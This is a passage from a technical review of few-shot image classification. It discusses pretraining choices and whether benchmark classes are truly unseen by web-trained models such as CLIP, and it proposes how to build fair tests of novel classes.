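Pretraining on more and broader data is the most reliable choice, because it helped on most targets in every comparison and helped more than any adaptation method did. Better architectures also helped, at every distance between the target and the pretraining data. Both choices still need to be checked on the target, since more pretraining data gave almost no gain on satellite images in FEWTRANS.

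The choice of training objective should depend on how far the new classes are from the source classes and how many examples of each new class are available. For classes close to the source, with one to ten images each, supervised pretraining works better than self-supervised pretraining, and losses or augmentations that separate the source classes more sharply can help. For distant classes, self-supervised features are at least as good with only a few images and clearly better with sixteen or more, while strong class separation and label mixing hurt performance. A team that doesn't know its target classes should prefer ordinary softmax cross-entropy to the losses that score higher on ImageNet.

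How much fine-tuning helps depends mostly on the kind of image. It adds little accuracy on photographs of flowers but about 8 points on quick drawings and plant diseases. Fine-tuning with fixed settings can also greatly reduce accuracy. Averaging over settings is the best safeguard tested so far that needs no extra labels.

No study has compared episodic training with ordinary further training as a second stage after large-scale pretraining, so it is uncertain how much of Hu and colleagues' gain on CIFAR-FS comes from the episodes themselves. It is also unclear whether DINOv2 leads because of its objective or its data, since nobody in these comparisons trained the other objectives on the same 142 million images. The lighter adaptation methods perform so similarly that their ranking may change with the next backbone.

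## Whether target classes are still new after training on web data

DINOv2 and CLIP, the strongest networks in FEWTRANS, were trained on 142 million and 400 million web images. Neither dataset has a list of classes, so nobody can check that a target class is absent from the training images.

Checking that target classes are new is easy when a network was pretrained on a fixed list of classes. Sariyildiz and colleagues, who built ImageNet-CoG, could be sure that a network trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet source classes had no labels for their target classes. But four of their 31 networks had also learned from web collections between 2 and about 1,000 times the size of ImageNet. Those collections might contain the target classes, so Sariyildiz and colleagues marked the four as "not directly comparable" with the others. The three with the most web data beat the ordinary ResNet-50 at every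 level of semantic distance, but the researchers advise taking this result "with a pinch of salt".

A web collection can contain a target class in several ways. It may include the test photographs themselves, since many benchmark images came from the web. More often it holds other photographs of the class, with captions that name it. It may also hold photographs whose captions leave the name out, such as a picture of a rare fungus captioned "found on my morning walk", so that the model sees the class without learning what it is called.

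### Recall or coverage

Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, argue that CLIP's high few-shot scores mostly reflect classes it already knows. They consider it almost certain that its training data overlap with common benchmarks, such as those made up of car or bird photographs. On this view, the support set only helps the model retrieve something it has already learned. This is of little use for recognising an emerging disease or a new type of AI-generated harmful content, which no earlier web collection can contain.

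The opposing position is that broad coverage is a legitimate solution to the few-shot problem. Ecologists who have five photographs of okapis and want to find more in a wildlife survey are no worse off if the model has already seen thousands of them. In earlier experiments, related source classes raised accuracy more than almost anything else, and web pretraining supplies them for most targets at once. Luo and colleagues follow this position in practice, since their criteria for choosing the FEWTRANS datasets did not include whether the classes occur in pretraining data.

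Both sides can accept the same scores but disagree about which users they apply to. A benchmark of common flowers and cars predicts a user's accuracy only if the user's own classes are about as common online. Some users have few labelled images because labelling is expensive, but others have few because their classes are rare, and rare classes tend to have few photographs on the web too. It therefore matters how quickly accuracy falls as a class becomes rarer.

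### Accuracy and frequency in the training data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this by searching the pretraining data for the test classes:

1. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, including class names such as "goldfish" and nouns from image captions.
2. They indexed every caption in the pretraining collections by its words and looked up each concept.
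3. They ran an image-tagging model over the pictures to find which ones show each concept.
4. They counted a picture only if both its caption and its content matched.

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so the study used ten models of the same type that others had trained on open collections of 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. In every collection, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. Suppose a class with 100 matching pictures has an accuracy of 30%, and each tenfold increase in pictures adds 10 points. Reaching 50% then takes 10,000 pictures, and 70% takes a million.

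A common class may also have more pictures that closely resemble the test images, which could produce the same relationship between frequency and accuracy. Udandarao and colleagues tested this by taking 200 million image-text pairs, removing the 50 million most similar to the test sets, and repeating the analysis with a model trained on the rest. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the relationship with frequency remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million entirely synthetic pairs.

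More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. Their frequencies were also strongly correlated across collections (0.63 to 0.97), so a concept that is rare in one crawl is probably rare in another. Udandarao and colleagues gathered 130,000 test images of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 image–text models they tested did worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points.

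This is good evidence that web-trained models know common classes much better than rare ones. The 20 points probably overstate the effect, because rare concepts are often fine-grained. A tropical kingbird, for example, is hard to tell from its relatives however many pictures a model has trained on. The gap also narrowed among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, which favours the coverage position. These scores come from class names alone, so they do not show how much a few examples would help.

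### Rare names and few examples

FEWTRANS supplies some of that evidence by comparing how common class names are with how much CLIP gains from adapting to the support set. It scores the names on the Zipf scale, a logarithmic measure of how often words occur in ordinary text. Rarer names went with larger gains, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between Zipf score and gain. The paper describes three kinds of unfamiliar name: Latin names of fungi, which CLIP's text encoder has rarely encountered, names of plant diseases that combine common words in rare ways, and aircraft names that are codes.

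The table compares CLIP's accuracy from class names alone with its accuracy after two kinds of fine-tuning on the support set. The last column shows the results of training an ordinary output layer on CLIP's image features, without the class names.

| Target | Example of a class name | Names only | Both encoders fine-tuned | Image encoder fine-tuned, no names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small everyday photographs | oak tree | 92.9% | 94.9% | 88.0% |
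| Aircraft | 707-320 | 69.2% | 78.8% | 70.7% |
| Satellite images | river | 64.4% | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Quick drawings | banana | 57.4% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Plant diseases | cedar apple rust leaf | 46.0% | 77.2% | 83.7% |
| Fungi | *Agaricus cupreobrunneus* | 38.7% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

On plant diseases and fungi, CLIP did better without the class names. On everyday photographs and aircraft, the names added 7 to 8 points even after fine-tuning, so those scores reflect a good deal of knowledge from pretraining.

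The correlation (p = 0.0039) is less secure than it looks because it comes from only eight datasets, and class names cannot be the whole explanation. Satellite images and quick drawings have everyday class names, yet they gained 24 and 19 points from fine-tuning both encoders, presumably because the images are unusual. A rare name is also weak evidence that the class was missing from the training data, since people post many photographs of mushrooms without giving their Latin names.

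### Classes that are new only to the prompt

The second FEWTRANS test of prompt learning is what researchers call a base-to-new test, in which CLIP adapts to some classes and then recognises others by name. The flower collection, for example, has 82 classes for adaptation and 20 "new" ones. Before any adaptation, CLIP classified the new flowers with 87.0% accuracy. It could hardly have done so without learning their names in pretraining, so these classes are new only to the prompt.

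The test measures whether adaptation damages existing knowledge, as prompt learning did on average. The damage was greatest where CLIP had specific knowledge to lose. On aircraft, the prompt-learning method CoOp lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 46.2%. On plant diseases, five of the six prompt-learning methods raised accuracy above CLIP's 59.2%, perhaps because the prompt had captured what photographs of diseased leaves look like in general. The test does not measure how well a model learns an unfamiliar class from examples, because the model gets no examples of the new classes.

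### Deleting classes from a trained model

Kravets and colleagues tried to make familiar classes new again. Retraining CLIP without them is out of reach, so they used unlearning, which alters a trained network to remove particular knowledge. Their method gives each weight two importance scores, F_f for the classes to forget and F_r for a set of other classes to keep. A weight changes only if F_f is more than α times F_r, and the method then multiplies it by

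min(λF_r / F_f, 1)

where α and λ are settings. With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with F_f = 50 and F_r = 1 shrinks to a fiftieth of its size, while one with F_f = 5 and F_r = 1 stays as it was.

One study made CLIP "forget" each of seven datasets in turn, then ran 13 few-shot methods on the forgotten dataset with 1 to 16 examples per class. Average accuracy fell by about 55 points. CoOp dropped from 71.4% to about 15%, and LoRA from 74.9% to 19.2%. Accuracy on five other datasets fell by only about 3 points or less, so the rest of the network's abilities were largely intact. The ranking of the methods also changed, so contaminated benchmarks may pick the wrong method as well as overstate accuracy.

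A network that has unlearned a class may not resemble one that never trained on it. To check, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models on ImageNet, each leaving out all dogs, all birds or all vehicles, and compared them with a model that had trained on every class and then unlearned the same group. SEPRES in the table is their method, which also trains an addition to each class's text features.

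| Classes removed | CoOp, never trained on them | CoOp, unlearned | SEPRES, never trained on them | SEPRES, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 2.6% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Birds | 1.9% | 4.7% | 17.5% | 34.7% |
| Vehicles | 4.3% | 5.6% | 19.9% | 24.2% |

They read the two conditions as similar. CoOp did score similarly in both, though its accuracies were too low to leave much room for a difference. SEPRES scored twice as high on unlearned birds as on birds that were truly absent, so unlearning seems to leave some information that a suitable method can recover. The same may be true of the full CLIP, where SEPRES got back to 76.9% with 16 examples per class.

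I would therefore not take the 55-point drop as the effect of novelty. Most of these methods classify an image by comparing it with the text features of the class names, and unlearning breaks that link. Unlearning also removes a whole domain at once. A biologist with a new species of bird can use a model trained on thousands of other birds, whereas the unlearned CLIP has lost all 200 species in the dataset.

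### Examples in the prompt

Current multimodal models can take the support set as part of their input, without training on it. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes tasks that are well defined without examples from tasks that only the examples define. "Which of these five breeds is this dog?" is in the first group, because a model that knows the breeds can answer correctly without looking at the support set.

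*Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (Wang, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters by testing three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 5-way 1-shot tasks from six standard benchmarks and six "novel" datasets, such as Lego bricks, hieroglyphs and Arabic sign language. Some runs replaced the class names with "Class 1" to "Class 5". In the table's last column, the model instead compares the query with one support image at a time, and the prediction is the class for which it scores "yes, same class" highest.

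| Model | Datasets | Names, no examples | Names, one example | Numbers, one example | Numbers, compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | Standard | 90.7% | 72.2% | 23.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Standard | 92.2% | 76.0% | 42.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | Standard | 95.1% | 84.9% | 28.9% | 88.9% |
| InternVL3 | Novel | 50.8% | 49.5% | 23.4% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Novel | 47.9% | 64.5% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
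| Qwen3-VL | Novel | 57.0% | 76.9% | 26.6% | 68.9% |

On the standard benchmarks, every model did worse when given examples, so a high score there is not evidence that a model learned from them. Without class names, two of the three models scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. The last column shows that the models had the visual information but did not use it when given the ordinary prompt.

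Wang and colleagues picked datasets on which models score poorly from class names alone and improve with an example. Calling these classes "novel" can mislead, because hieroglyphs and yoga poses are certainly on the web. The models classify them poorly, but their training data may have included them.

### Invented objects and newly named species

*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) tests models on classes that none of them can have learned by name. Its synthetic images show creatures that vary in shape, texture and surface pattern, and one of these attributes defines the class. The model sees one positive example and a few negative ones. For example, if the negatives share the positive's texture and pattern but not its cat-like shape, shape must define the class. Each task has two positive and six negative queries. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of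 the accuracies on positive and negative queries, so a model that always answers "no" gets 0.5.

| Model | Overall | Shape defines the class | Texture | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.904 | 0.962 | 0.929 | 0.820 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.886 | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 4 31B, the best open model | 0.671 | 0.762 | 0.665 | 0.586 |
| SigLIP image features | 0.615 | 0.703 | 0.603 | 0.539 |

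The two commercial models can learn a new class from examples in the prompt. The prompt also told them that one shape, texture or pattern defined the class, and both did considerably worse without that hint. Most of the open models scored near 0.5. Frozen image features also did poorly, because overall similarity is no guide when only one attribute matters, which is rarely the case in ordinary few-shot tasks.

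The same benchmark includes 297 species, nearly all of them animals, that biologists have formally described since 2025. The negatives are other species from the same phylum, class, order, family or genus, so the tasks range from easy to very fine-grained. Telling a new species from its close relatives remained difficult, and guiding the model's reasoning step by step helped little at the finest level.

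This is the closest existing test of the situation that proponents of the recall position worry about, but it has two weaknesses. First, a species can appear in photographs for years before anyone names it, often under a relative's name. Second, the positive images come from articles about new species, while the negatives come from iNaturalist, a site for nature observations, so a model might separate the two partly by the style of photograph.

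Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, gave invented names to 90 generated objects: 30 familiar ones, 30 hybrids such as a boar-toaster, and 30 that resemble nothing real. Five models from 2024 and 2025 were shown an object with its name and then asked to name altered versions of it. They used the new name most readily for the wholly new objects and least readily for the familiar ones, where a name like "blomwich" competes with "chair". Familiarity with an object helps when the user's names match those on the web, but it hindered the models here. In 2,400 judgments, people were also stricter than the models about how far an object could change and still keep its name.

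### New to which model?

Whether a class is new now depends on the model. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind FEWTRANS, formalise this in *What Remains OOD?*. They count a model as recognising a concept in an image if the similarity between the image and the concept's name exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold separately for each model, so that only about 5% of unrelated images would pass it for any name on their list.

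One study tested 37 image–text models on 30,752 images of 553 concepts, including recent, fictional and culturally specific ones. Recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%, and no model reached 60% on a harder subset. Recognition did not improve steadily with newer models, averaging 73.6% on the full set for models from 2022, 62.9% for 2023 and 72.5% for 2025.

The definition is sensible, but the scores reflect both unfamiliar concepts and mislabelled images. The harder subset consists of images that an older CLIP model matched poorly to their assigned concept. Some of these will be pictures that a web search returned by mistake, and a model is right not to recognise the concept in them.

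### What a test of unseen classes requires

Each of these tests leaves out something that another one controls, and a sound test has to combine them.

The images and the class names should both be more recent than the training data of every model in the comparison. Where the pretraining data are open, a search like that of Udandarao and colleagues can replace this date requirement, provided it covers pictures as well as captions. The organisers should then run each model with the class names and no examples. If a model scores well above chance, the classes are not new to it, even if they passed the date check. A further run with the examples, and with numbers in place of names, shows whether the model is using the examples.

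The test also needs a control for difficulty, for the same reason as in the experiments that held out dogs. Each new species could be paired with one from the same genus that biologists named decades ago, with photographs of both from the same source. If a model scores 80% on tasks made of the familiar species and 65% on tasks made of the new ones, being new lowers accuracy by about 15 points. Without the familiar species, the 65% could just mean that beetles are hard to classify. The comparison should also include a frozen image encoder with a nearest-centroid rule, since SigLIP's image features alone reached 72.6% on the novel datasets in the tests by Wang and colleagues, about the same as the multimodal models scored without class names.

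Someone who only wants to know how well a model will do on their own task needs less than this. The most useful addition to existing benchmarks for them would be accuracy broken down by how common each class is on the web. A museum working with an obscure script would then not have to rely on an average dominated by common classes such as cats and cars.

Tests of new classes also go out of date. A beetle species named in 2025 may have hundreds of captioned photographs online by the time the next model is trained, and the organisers would then have to rebuild the test with other species.
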